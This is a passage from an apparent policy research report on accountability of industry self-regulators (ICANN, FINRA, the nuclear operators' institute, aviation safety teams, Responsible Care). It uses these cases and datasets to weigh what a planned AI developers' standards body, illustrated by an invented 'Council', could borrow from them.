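The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, or ICANN, administers the internet's address directory. It is a private non-profit, founded in California in 1998, and for its first 18 years it did part of its work under contract to the US Department of Commerce. The contract gave the department some leverage. In 2012, for example, the department found that no bid for the next contract met its requirements, and ICANN won the contract only after bidding again.

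ICANN drew heavy criticism in its first four years. In *Pathologies of Accountability*, Koppell (2005) argued that people who demanded accountability from it wanted different things, and he distinguished five meanings of the word. These meanings are easier to tell apart when applied to the invented Council's decision to raise its break-in limit from 10 to 40.

| Meaning | Question | The Council's new limit |
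|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Did the organisation disclose how it performed? | Yes, if it published the limit and the test data |
| Liability | Did it face consequences for its performance? | No, if nobody there lost funding or a job |
| Controllability | Did it do what its principal wanted? | Yes, since its members wanted a higher limit |
| Responsibility | Did it follow the rules? | Yes, if the vote complied with its bylaws |
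| Responsiveness | Did it meet the demands or needs of those it serves? | No, if hospitals needed a strict test |

The Council could therefore claim to be accountable in three of Koppell's five senses, while its critics truthfully called it unaccountable in the other two. Koppell's list is much broader than Bovens's definition. Liability is the item closest to that definition, and controllability is close to political control when the principal is a legislature.

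Koppell mainly argues that conflicting expectations make an organisation less effective, a condition he calls "multiple accountabilities disorder". The Council might raise its limit to please its members, lower it after hospitals complain, and then suspend it while lawyers check the bylaws. Developers would have no stable standard to test against, and nobody would be satisfied. ICANN fits this description, but it is a single case of a very young organisation, and young organisations have difficulties for many reasons.

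A later dispute over .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, illustrates the conflict. In 2005 ICANN's board agreed to negotiate with the company that wanted to run it. The Department of Commerce received thousands of complaints and asked for a delay, and in 2007 the board rejected the proposal. An independent panel concluded in 2010 that the board had not applied its own documented policy neutrally. The panel's decision wasn't binding, but the board approved the domain in 2011 even though some governments still objected. In Koppell's terms, the board was responsive to those governments when it rejected the domain, and responsible when it approved it, because it was then following its own rules.

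Critics also doubted that ICANN's many public consultations made it answer to anyone. *ICANN, Inc* (2009), a paper from the Internet Governance Project, points out that private corporations normally answer to members or shareholders, to customers who can go elsewhere, and to courts or public regulators. It argues that none of these applied to ICANN, which instead offered the public opportunities to comment. The paper examines three reforms and concludes that participation can displace accountability. For example, an organisation might respond to an objection by holding another consultation, leave its decision unchanged, and still truthfully report that it listened.

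BTW Media's *Accountability metrics that count meetings instead of corrections* suggests judging ICANN's accountability by how many decisions it reversed after a challenge and how long the remedies took. ICANN publishes a large record of its meetings, comments and reviews, but that record doesn't establish that it corrects mistakes. The same measures would suit an AI standards body, provided that outsiders could challenge its decisions.

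The American government lost its contractual leverage over ICANN when it ended their contract in October 2016. To replace that leverage, ICANN's new bylaws gave several powers to an "Empowered Community" of five groups, which represent address registries, managers of country domains, organisations concerned with general domains such as .com, governments, and ordinary users. BTW Media's *ICANN's Articles Without Members* explains that the community formally appoints directors and can remove them. It also has the right to inspect records and have matters investigated. "Fundamental Bylaws" protect specified powers.

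These powers have limits. The designers chose not to make the community ICANN's sole legal member. Directors owe their duties to ICANN rather than to the group that nominated them, so a group cannot give its nominee orders. Removing the whole board normally requires the support of four of the five groups, so a group angry about one decision has to persuade three others. Although the community is outside the board, companies that sell domain names take part in it, so it is not wholly independent of the industry.

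ICANN also remained subject to Californian law. In 2020 its board had to decide whether to let a private equity firm buy the non-profit operator of .org addresses for about $1.1 billion. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable corporations in the state, urged the board to refuse, and about two weeks later it did. Many charities had also objected, so his letter may not have been decisive. Still, an official with legal powers was asking questions, so the claim in *ICANN, Inc* that outside regulation did not apply seems too strong. A trade association of AI developers would probably face less supervision of this kind, because it exists to serve its members rather than a charitable purpose.

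An AI body could copy the right to remove directors fairly easily, but deciding who should hold it would be harder. At ICANN, five groups with partly opposed interests share the right. If the community around an AI body consisted of five developers, copying the right would give them a power they already have as members.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the reported model for the planned AI body, regulates American securities brokers. Brokers had made rules for one another since a 1792 agreement that led to the New York Stock Exchange. When Congress began to regulate the industry in the 1930s, it kept self-regulation but required national associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government regulator. Only one such association has ever existed. It began in 1939 and became FINRA through a merger in 2007.

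The Sixth Circuit's *Smith v. SEC* (2026), a federal appeals court decision, explains how FINRA and the SEC divide the work. The government neither funds FINRA nor chooses its leaders. FINRA writes rules, which the SEC reviews and can change. FINRA also disciplines brokers, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. If a broker ignores a penalty, FINRA cannot ask a court to enforce it, but the SEC can. The SEC can also censure FINRA or remove its officers. FINRA is therefore both a forum to which brokers answer and an actor that must itself answer to a government agency.

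Membership has been compulsory for brokers since 1983, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its brokerage business, whereas Arden could leave the Council and stay in business. FINRA can also discipline some people who never registered with it. Eric Smith had not registered, but he controlled a member firm. FINRA found that he had raised money from investors with misleading documents, barred him from associating with any member and ordered him to pay $130,000 in restitution. The Sixth Circuit held that Congress had given FINRA authority over anyone who controls a member. A similar clause in an AI law could reach a parent company or chief executive who had never signed a membership agreement.

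In the 1990s the government had to discipline FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). NASD owned Nasdaq, a stock market whose dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that, for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at their customers' expense, and suggested that the dealers were coordinating. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to police the dealers. It censured NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better supervision.

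Stone's argument would lead one to doubt this outcome, in which a government regulator forced a private body to change. But Christie and Schultz could detect the problem because dealers' quotes were available to researchers, whereas AI test results are public only if a developer chooses to publish them. Formal supervision had also not been enough, since the association had been registered with the SEC for more than half a century before anyone noticed the missing eighths.

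Many recent complaints come from brokers who think FINRA is too powerful. Frank Black, who ran a small securities firm in North Carolina, waited ten years for a court to hear his case, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026). FINRA took four years to investigate and penalise him, the SEC took four to decide his appeal, and a second round took two. The sanctions came to a little over $70,000. The Alliance also claims that SEC commissioners usually know nothing of FINRA's investigations while they are under way. It is a campaigning law group, and one of its lawyers argued Smith's case, so its account deserves some caution. If the dates are right, though, they show that a right of appeal can be of little use for years.

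The legal objection to FINRA is that Congress has given government power to a private organisation without enough supervision, which would violate the private nondelegation doctrine in US law. According to *FINRA Under Fire*, a summary of the litigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the challengers argue that FINRA is either private and has too much unsupervised power, or governmental and has its cases decided by officials who were not appointed as the constitution requires.

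The challengers have won only a narrow victory so far. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to take the case, and on the same day FINRA proposed a rule to delay expulsions until after SEC review. Smith dropped his own nondelegation claim once FINRA conceded that it acts "subordinately" to the SEC. The Sixth Circuit refused him a full rehearing in July 2026 (Bantz, 2026, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*). In October a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to impose fines through its own disciplinary procedure (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

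One judge in Smith's case, Judge Murphy, doubted that the government could make people give up a jury trial to get a licence, a question that would matter for AI. FINRA defends its procedures by appealing to a long tradition of voluntary self-regulation. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary of his opinion, Murphy replied that brokers in the nineteenth century could choose whether to join an exchange and accept its rules. Since 1983 the government has made membership a condition of working in the industry. Murphy did not settle whether that condition can include giving up a jury trial.

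Anyone who wants to copy FINRA therefore faces a trade-off. A voluntary AI body would largely avoid these constitutional problems, but developers could leave it. If American law made membership compulsory, the body could punish developers effectively, but courts might require a government agency to review its most serious decisions. That agency would need staff who understood AI testing well enough to disagree with the body, and it would have to decide cases faster than the SEC decided Black's.

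A body with compulsory powers can also gain legal protection. Ruscoe (2026), in *FINRA's 'Absolute Immunity' Claim Fails, Broker-Dealers Say*, reported that in June 2026 two brokerage firms were contesting FINRA's claim to absolute immunity. They accuse FINRA of interfering with applications to Nasdaq to push them into a settlement, but this is unproven. If courts grant such immunity to an AI body, people harmed by its decisions won't be able to sue it and will have to rely on the government regulator.

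### The nuclear institute and aviation safety

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had reason to fear that another serious accident anywhere could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations by the end of that year. Joseph Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared danger.

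The institute sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. They compare the plant with the institute's standards and grade it. The institute does not publish the grades, but its president presents them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives. The head of the worst plant has to sit among colleagues who know that failures there threaten their own companies. A bad grade can also be expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the institute's assessments into account.

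This is an unusually strong form of peer accountability. The plant's managers have to explain themselves, the other executives can judge them, and the consequences include embarrassment and higher insurance premiums. The engineers who inspect a plant also know what to look for, while most parliamentary committees do not.

Peer pressure had less effect on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The institute criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then harshly condemned the company's management, and the top executives left in 1988. The institute may have hastened their departure, but they had resisted its criticism while the plant was running. That criticism probably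 carried more weight once the commission had closed the plant and the company was losing money every day.

Outsiders learn little about this. The institute voluntarily gave the commission some of its safety reports on condition that it keep them confidential. A campaign group sued to obtain them, and in 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the commission could withhold them. Confidentiality may well make engineers franker about mistakes, as Marcussen and Torfing's hypothesis about shielded networks would suggest. But it also prevents people living near a plant from checking whether the institute is strict.

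AI developers resemble the nuclear companies in that an accident at one could bring public anger and new laws on all of them. But most of the institute's members in its early years were local monopolies, so a company lost no customers by helping another run its plant better. An AI developer that explains how it fixed a dangerous fault may help a rival release its next model sooner. It may even gain customers if the rival has an accident. An accident at one developer threatens the others only if the public blames the whole industry, and developers may not expect that. The nuclear commission could also close a plant, whereas an AI body would have no comparable regulator behind it unless a legislature created one.

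Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic about such comparisons. They draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation, and argue that voluntary initiatives can make good use of AI companies' expertise and resources. Five of their recommendations are for industry consortia and two are for national regulators, so they see a role for government in voluntary initiatives too.

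To encourage candour without giving up enforcement, the United States has since 1976 let pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes in confidence to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, though not for crimes or accidents. AI developers could similarly report failed tests to a government institute that had no power to punish them, while a separate regulator kept its powers to investigate. This would help people learn from failures, but it would not by itself hold anyone to account.

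Aviation also has the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which the regulator, airlines, manufacturers and unions agree on voluntary safety measures. The team reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Aircraft and training improved over the same period, so nobody can attribute the whole fall to the team. Airlines could not have hidden a failure for long, because crashes become public. But if an AI standards body loosened a test too far, years might pass before anyone was harmed, and the harm might then be hard to trace to the test.

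### What a few famous cases can establish

One well-documented case can disprove a sweeping claim. The SEC's 1996 action against the brokers' association, for example, refutes the idea that private regulators always escape government control. Cases can also reveal a mechanism, because a researcher can follow events in order. At Peach Bottom, the sequence of criticism, shutdown and resignations suggests that peer pressure worked better with a regulator behind it, which a list of plants and their grades would not have shown.

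Case studies are much worse at establishing how often something happens. Nobody can calculate what proportion of self-regulators do their job well from ICANN, FINRA and the nuclear institute. Koppell's study comes closest to measuring frequency, because he compared hybrids with agencies that did similar work. But he studied a small number of American organisations, and his average may not apply to other kinds.

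This problem is worse when scholars study only the famous successes. Suppose 100 industries each set up a safety body, and 90 of these bodies have a strong government regulator behind them. If nine of those 90 succeed, and one of the other ten does, the success rate is 10 per cent with or without a regulator. Scholars who wrote only about the ten successes would find a regulator behind nine of them, and might think they had discovered something important. However carefully they worked, they could not learn that the regulator made no difference without studying the failures too.

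Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are famous partly because they collapsed, and ICANN because so many people quarrelled over it. Simpson and colleagues looked at aviation and nuclear power as industries where consortia had been "key to improving safety outcomes". Studying prominent cases like these is a sensible way to collect good ideas, but it doesn't show an AI developer how likely those ideas are to work. Estimating that likelihood requires comparing many companies inside and outside a scheme, as some researchers have done with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme.

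All of these organisations also developed with government backing. Congress chartered the mortgage companies, the SEC supervised the brokers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the plants, and ICANN spent its first 18 years under agreements with the Department of Commerce. Their successes may therefore have depended on government backing that a body founded by AI developers would lack. ICANN since 2016 is the closest to an exception, but it inherited a monopoly over the internet's address directory, and no AI standards body has a similar monopoly over testing.

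## Datasets and surveys of transnational networks

Some researchers have tried to find out how common accountability problems are by comparing different kinds of networks, listing hundreds of initiatives, or surveying companies that use international standards. This work comes closer to testing Stone's argument, although most of it covers networks that include governments.

### Whether officials answer to politicians

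In *An accountability deficit?*, van Osch, de Ruiter and Yesilkagit (2021) examined whom Dutch civil servants working in transgovernmental networks, which contain only government bodies, had to answer to. They expected this to depend on what a network does and who runs it. Some networks only exchange information, while others harmonise rules by agreeing on standards for each country to apply at home. Some are run mainly by their members, and others have a secretariat that steers the work.

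The study selects one network for each of the four combinations and predicts which type of accountability would dominate in it. Under professional accountability, officials answer to fellow experts; under bureaucratic accountability, to their supervisors; under legal accountability, to outside auditors or courts that check compliance with rules; and under political accountability, to a minister or parliament.

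| Network | What it does | Who runs it | Predicted type | Type found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPEL (environmental law) | Exchanges information | Members | Professional | Professional |
| EReg (vehicle and driver registration) | Exchanges information | Secretariat | Bureaucratic | Bureaucratic |
| WENRA (nuclear safety) | Harmonises rules | Members | Political | No dominant type |
| EA (accreditation) | Harmonises rules | Secretariat | Legal | Legal |

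The researchers drew on 26 interviews, 11 working days of observed meetings, and several hundred documents and news articles. Because three of the four predictions held, they concluded that the accountability deficit is smaller than many scholars claim.

That conclusion depends on what counts as success. The study counted a network as a success if it had the predicted type of accountability, but only one of the four predictions involved politicians, and that prediction failed. Officials did not answer mainly to elected politicians in any of the four networks. The study therefore supports Papadopoulos's concern that peers take over from politicians at least as much as it supports the claim that this concern is exaggerated.

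Van Osch and colleagues reply that information networks hardly affect national policy. If Dutch environmental inspectors compare experiences with Danish ones, parliament misses little by not asking about it. This seems reasonable for IMPEL and EReg but not for WENRA, whose members agree on nuclear safety levels and then put them into national rules. The researchers themselves call WENRA's deficit severe.

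When WENRA drafted new safety levels, the Dutch nuclear regulator consulted its own experts and the directors of nuclear installations, whose companies would have to follow the standard. Dutch ministries took no part, because the regulator had its own mandate to develop safety rules. One interviewee recalled that in parliamentary debates somebody from the regulator sat beside the minister "telling her what to do". In 2020 the Dutch government took first steps towards giving politicians some control, too late for the study to judge the results.

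The accreditation network had the strictest arrangement. Its members are national bodies that check whether laboratories and certifiers are competent. Every four years a team from other countries audits each member, and the network can suspend or expel one that fails. Expulsion would make it harder for companies in that country to prove that their products met European standards. An AI standards body could copy the audits more easily than the threat of expulsion.

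In her 2022 thesis on the same four networks, van Osch adds that the officials mostly did their part by taking notes, annotating agendas and reporting to their organisations, but political forums seldom asked them anything. Even in the accreditation case, the ministry often had no questions about the results it received. An official in the environmental network told the ministry and others what the Dutch position would be, took silence as agreement, and seldom heard any objection. Exceptions included questions in the Belgian parliament about reactor safety. Stone expected politicians to find networks hard to control, but most of these politicians had not really tried to control them.

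The evidence is thinnest for the two networks that write standards. Both refused to let researchers observe their meetings, and the article draws on only four interviews about WENRA and three about the accreditation network. All the interviewees were Dutch, and all four networks had close links with the European Union. Each combination of function and management appears in only one network, and each network works in a different policy field. WENRA may have lacked political accountability because its members ran it, or because few politicians understand nuclear engineering. Van Osch suggests comparing networks within one field, which would help to separate these explanations. She also notes that accreditation bodies audit others as their regular work, so it is unsurprising that they audit each other.

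The results may not apply to company staff, who do not report to a minister. An AI developer's engineer on a committee may take notes as carefully as a civil servant, but the developer owns the notes, and a parliament would probably need a special legal power to see them. The finding that politicians seldom ask questions seems more likely to apply to AI standards. If they rarely question their own officials about nuclear safety levels, they may well neglect the details of a test for AI models, even while AI is in the news every day.

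### How many initiatives have governments, secretariats and enforcement

*Transnational public-private governance initiatives in world politics* (Westerwinter, 2019) introduces the largest dataset on mixed networks. The dataset covers 636 initiatives, founded between 1885 and 2017, in which states or intergovernmental organisations work with companies and civil society on cross-border problems.

All 636 initiatives have some public participation because Westerwinter's definition requires it. The dataset therefore can't be used to measure how often companies make international rules without any government, and it would exclude a body made up only of AI developers. Few of the initiatives deal with dangerous technology. A count in Global Challenges lists 90 in commerce, 74 in human rights and 60 in science and technology, but only three in nuclear proliferation.

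Reinsberg and Westerwinter (2019), in *The global governance of international development*, write that such initiatives "often, though not always" lack independent secretariats and formal rules for monitoring, enforcement and settling disputes. One exception is the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Donors set it up in 2002 as a foundation under Swiss law, with a governing board, a secretariat and legal personality, so a parliament or court that wants to question it can at least identify which organization to contact.

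Perhaps one in five of the initiatives has both a secretariat and a founding document. This estimate starts from the 131 initiatives in which the European Union takes part, 28 per cent of which have both features. The Union seems to prefer formal initiatives. A statistical model of the same data puts its probability of joining at 38 per cent if an initiative has both features and 23 per cent otherwise, so the share among all initiatives must be lower than 28 per cent. If 19 initiatives in every 100 had both features, the Union would join about 7 of those and 19 of the other 81. About 27 per cent of the initiatives it joined would then have both features, which is close to the observed share. The estimate is rough because the model's probabilities apply to initiatives that are average in other respects.

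A secretariat doesn't guarantee monitoring or enforcement. The vehicle registration network that van Osch studied had a secretariat and regular reports but hardly any sanctions. The Council, the invented AI body, could employ fifty people and still have no power to inspect a developer's test results.

A smaller database covers organisations whose work is more like the Council's. MSI Integrity's *Introducing the MSI Database* describes a catalogue of 45 transnational initiatives that set standards for companies and governments, with information on their scope, governance and operations. This information can help show whether a body's rules allow outsiders to complain, but finding out whether complaints ever changed a decision would require studying the decisions themselves.

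### How often initiatives lapse

Stone argued that temporary networks are hard to hold accountable. Testing this would first require knowing how many networks are temporary. Much of the early evidence comes from the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, which encouraged governments, companies and campaign groups to form voluntary partnerships and register them with the United Nations. *Public–Private Partnerships for Sustainable Development* (2012), edited by Philipp Pattberg, Frank Biermann, Sander Chan and Ayşem Mert, examines the results using a database of about 330 partnerships.

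The researchers compared what each partnership had promised with what it had visibly produced. If a partnership had promised training, for example, they looked for courses. According to a later summary by Pattberg and Oscar Widerberg, about 38 per cent of the partnerships had little or no measurable output. Another 26 per cent were active, but their activities had no direct connection with their stated goals.

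These figures measure inactivity rather than closure. Some partnerships with no output may never have started, and others may have worked without publishing anything. Registering was also easy, so the list probably included many proposals with no money or staff. A standards body founded by several rich AI developers would be less likely to fail for lack of funds.

Westerwinter's dataset suggests a much lower rate of closure. Of the 636 initiatives, 567 were still operating in 2017, so about 11 per cent had ended. (The number is approximate because Westerwinter also gives 567 as the total for 2014.) But he and his colleagues found many of the initiatives through websites, and an initiative that closed in 1990 is unlikely to have one. Many others date from the late 1990s or later and had not had much time to fail. If 5 per cent of surviving initiatives closed every year, half of those founded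 in any given year would be gone after about 14 years, but a dataset full of young initiatives would contain few closures. A survival study that followed each initiative from its founding could correct for differences in age, but not for initiatives that nobody recorded.

Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) classified about 52 per cent of the international economic organisations it examined as alive, 10 per cent as dead and 38 per cent as "zombies", which still operated but made little progress towards their goals. These organisations are a poor comparison for an AI body in many ways because their members are states, but the results suggest that counting only formal closures would miss most of the organisations that have stopped being useful.

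None of these figures measure how often a network closes and reappears under another name, a possibility that worried Stone. Reinsberg and Westerwinter argue that states are reluctant to create a new organisation when an existing one does similar work. AI developers may be less reluctant, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum and are reportedly planning another body.

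### Whether a short life reduces accountability

A short-lived network is not necessarily less accountable. If a body's mandate expires every three years and an outsider decides whether to renew it, the outsider has a regular chance to question the body. The US government had this role with ICANN until 2016. If a health ministry accepted the Council's certificates for three years at a time, the Council would have a good reason to explain, before the third year ended, why it had raised its break-in limit.

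A long life doesn't ensure a network's accountability either, because politicians need a reason to ask questions as well as the time. WENRA has existed since 1999, but Dutch ministries still had no part in its work when van Osch and her colleagues studied it.

Dormant bodies may be a bigger problem than closed ones. Hospitals would presumably notice if the Council closed, because nobody would be issuing certificates. But if it only stopped updating its tests, its old certificates might remain on developers' websites for years, and there might be nobody at its office to answer inquiries. Closure damages accountability most when the body's records disappear and its members have no duty to answer for its actions. A founding agreement could deal with much of this by naming an archive and making each member responsible for past decisions. These arguments are untested, because the studies of inactive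 and closed organisations did not record whether a parliament, court or regulator had tried to question them.

### Who gains influence over international standards

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private bodies that write international standards. They looked at ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which set product standards, and at the International Accounting Standards Board. They also surveyed companies in several countries and industries about how the companies took part in standard-setting and what influence they had.

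Countries had more influence when their companies learned of proposals early and their representatives could present a single position. Economic power did not explain who had influence. In most European countries, a single body represents the country at ISO, passes news to companies and combines their views into one position. The United States has hundreds of standards organisations, many of which compete with each other, so American companies tended to hear of proposals late and had more trouble agreeing on a position.

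In accounting, the Americans had the advantage because the United States had a single established standard-setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, while European arrangements were more divided. This reversal is the strongest part of the evidence, because the United States should have done well in both fields if market size alone determined influence.

The surveys relied on companies to report their own influence, and companies may overrate it or blame a defeat on late information. A company that cares little about a standard may also hear about it late because it wasn't looking, in which case earlier notice would not have helped. A survey of businesses also provides no information about patients or consumers who never took part.

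Timing would matter because objections are harder to accept once the work is done. Suppose the Council begins a new break-in test in January by deciding what counts as a success. By September its members have built the test, run it on their models and agreed on a limit. The Council then invites comments, and a group of hospitals objects that the definition leaves out attacks on medical devices. Dealing with this comment would have taken an afternoon in January, but accepting it now would mean rebuilding the test and repeating the runs, so the Council has a strong reason to refuse even if the hospitals are right.

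AI developers have a stronger position than the companies in these surveys because they can sit on the drafting committee themselves, without a national body to represent them. Smaller developers, customers and governments are the ones who need early information. A legislature that first sees a test when somebody proposes to write it into law is in the same position as the hospitals in September. Publishing drafts helps only if they appear while changes are still easy to make and outsiders have enough staff to read them.

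### Which of Stone's claims researchers have measured

Researchers have only partly tested Stone's claim that hybrid bodies respond less to politicians and publics. Büthe and Mattli's results suggest that private standard-setters respond unevenly, and mostly to those who are organised and get involved early. Koppell compared American hybrids with government agencies doing the same work, but Büthe and Mattli made no such comparison for private standard-setters, so nobody can tell from their surveys whether private bodies respond less overall.

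Estimates of how many transnational initiatives are inactive vary greatly with the sample, and researchers have not measured whether inactive or short-lived initiatives are harder to hold to account.

Stone also argued that people in more private offices are harder to control. A good test would compare company employees with civil servants on similar committees. The van Osch studies include only civil servants, and Westerwinter's unit of analysis is the initiative rather than the person. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) reviewed research on governance shared among governments, companies and civil society, and listed large datasets, survey data and comparisons across many cases among the gaps. Several of the datasets described here date from about that time or later, but they mainly record who belongs to an initiative and how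 it is organised.

Political control is the hardest part to measure. Researchers would need a list of occasions when a legislature or minister asked a network to change a decision, and how the network responded. The list would still omit requests politicians never made because they expected a refusal or had not heard of the network.

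## Statistical comparisons and a field experiment on self-regulation and paid auditors

The American chemical industry is unusually well suited to studies that compare members of a self-regulatory scheme with non-members, because many companies never joined its scheme and the government has collected reports of toxic emissions from individual plants since 1987. These studies test whether an industry body improves its members' behaviour, not whether the body is accountable to anyone else.

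### Responsible Care and the rest of the industry

After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the reputation of the whole chemical industry suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe.

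Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it did not specify how much a company had to reduce its pollution. One member could in principle comply by using less office paper, and another by phasing out a toxic solvent. Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outside check was required. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for poor performance.

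King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members at any one time. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry. They rated a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than predicted, and a company as improving if its plants' scores got better from one year to the next.

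Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. King and Lenox also ran a stricter comparison that controlled for all permanent differences between companies, so it relied on the few that joined or left the programme during the study. It also found slower improvement among members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement.

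Measurement error may also have hidden an effect. King and Lenox estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from a production figure that the plants reported themselves. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of a later study, warn that plants might report the same 20 per cent fall in output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

The comparison before and after 1990 is more surprising. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution among non-members, and comparing members with non-members would miss that benefit. Members may also have made the cheap improvements already, leaving them less room to improve.

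Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association could therefore have pointed to large reductions by its members even if its programme had contributed nothing. Its current figures still lack a comparison with non-members. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) gives only its own 6 per cent reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. An AI standards body that announced a fall in its members' failed tests would need to show that other developers had not improved just as much.

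### What joining did to pollution and accidents

Companies choose whether to join, so any simple comparison of members with non-members is suspect. For example, if the companies that find pollution hardest to reduce are the most eager to join because they want advice, members would improve slowly even with good advice.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant whose pollution they were measuring. For example, regulators in New Jersey might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Membership would then cost Dow less, because it already had to do some of the work that membership requires, so the whole company would be more likely to join. But New Jersey's rules would not directly change emissions from Dow's plant in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants become dirtier or cleaner when their owners join for such reasons, the programme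 is a more plausible cause.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used this method in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* to study 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, relative to comparable plants. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

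The method fails if events in New Jersey affect Louisiana in some other way. For example, Dow might move its dirtiest production south to escape regulators in New Jersey, and the resulting pollution would be wrongly attributed to the programme. An earlier draft of the paper, which covered fewer plants, also found no average reduction, but it found increases only in some versions of the analysis. The absence of a benefit is therefore more certain than the estimated increase of 15.9 per cent.

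The programme did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that participation made accidents less likely. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and gets into the newspapers, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on the neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI body might help developers prevent failures that embarrass them or interrupt their service, but do less about harm to people who aren't their customers.

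Research on other voluntary schemes is inconclusive. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful.

### Adverse selection and expulsion

King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join a scheme because its label hides how bad they are. It differs from moral hazard, in which a company makes less effort after joining because the label protects it.

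In theory, adverse selection can destroy a scheme. If three developers whose safety deserves scores of 90, 60 and 30 all hold the same certificate, and customers can't tell them apart, customers will treat each as a 60. The best developer is undervalued and leaves, so the average falls to 45. The middle one then has the same reason to leave, and eventually only the worst holds the certificate. This didn't happen in Responsible Care. Its membership stayed fairly stable, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join.

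A more charitable explanation is that dirty companies may join a scheme that spreads good practice because they have the most to learn from others. Only their later performance can show whether they joined for the advice or the label, and the pollution studies suggest that the advice did not help much.

A believable threat of expulsion could keep careless developers out of the Council, the invented AI standards body, even before it has expelled anybody. Suppose the Council's certificate is worth 10 to any developer, and expulsion would bring a loss of 30 through bad publicity. A careful developer with a 5 per cent chance of expulsion can expect to gain 8.5 by joining. A careless one with a 50 per cent chance can expect to lose 5, so it stays away.

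Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this idea in a 2003 article that compared the programmes of four American trade associations. They reported that heavy polluters were less inclined to join where the association would expel members for breaking its rules. This fits the theory, but the programmes were in different industries and differed in many other ways. Members decide whether to adopt an expulsion rule, so an association that has one may have had more conscientious members to begin with.

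King and Lenox argued that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", because trade associations face legal and practical difficulties in punishing their own members. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear institute, which was backed by a government regulator. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Responsible Care began requiring independent certification in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. The poor results therefore describe the old version, which relied on self-assessment.

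### When companies keep their promises

Some companies do what they promise without the threat of expulsion. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked when a facility that had committed to self-regulation went on to comply better with the law.

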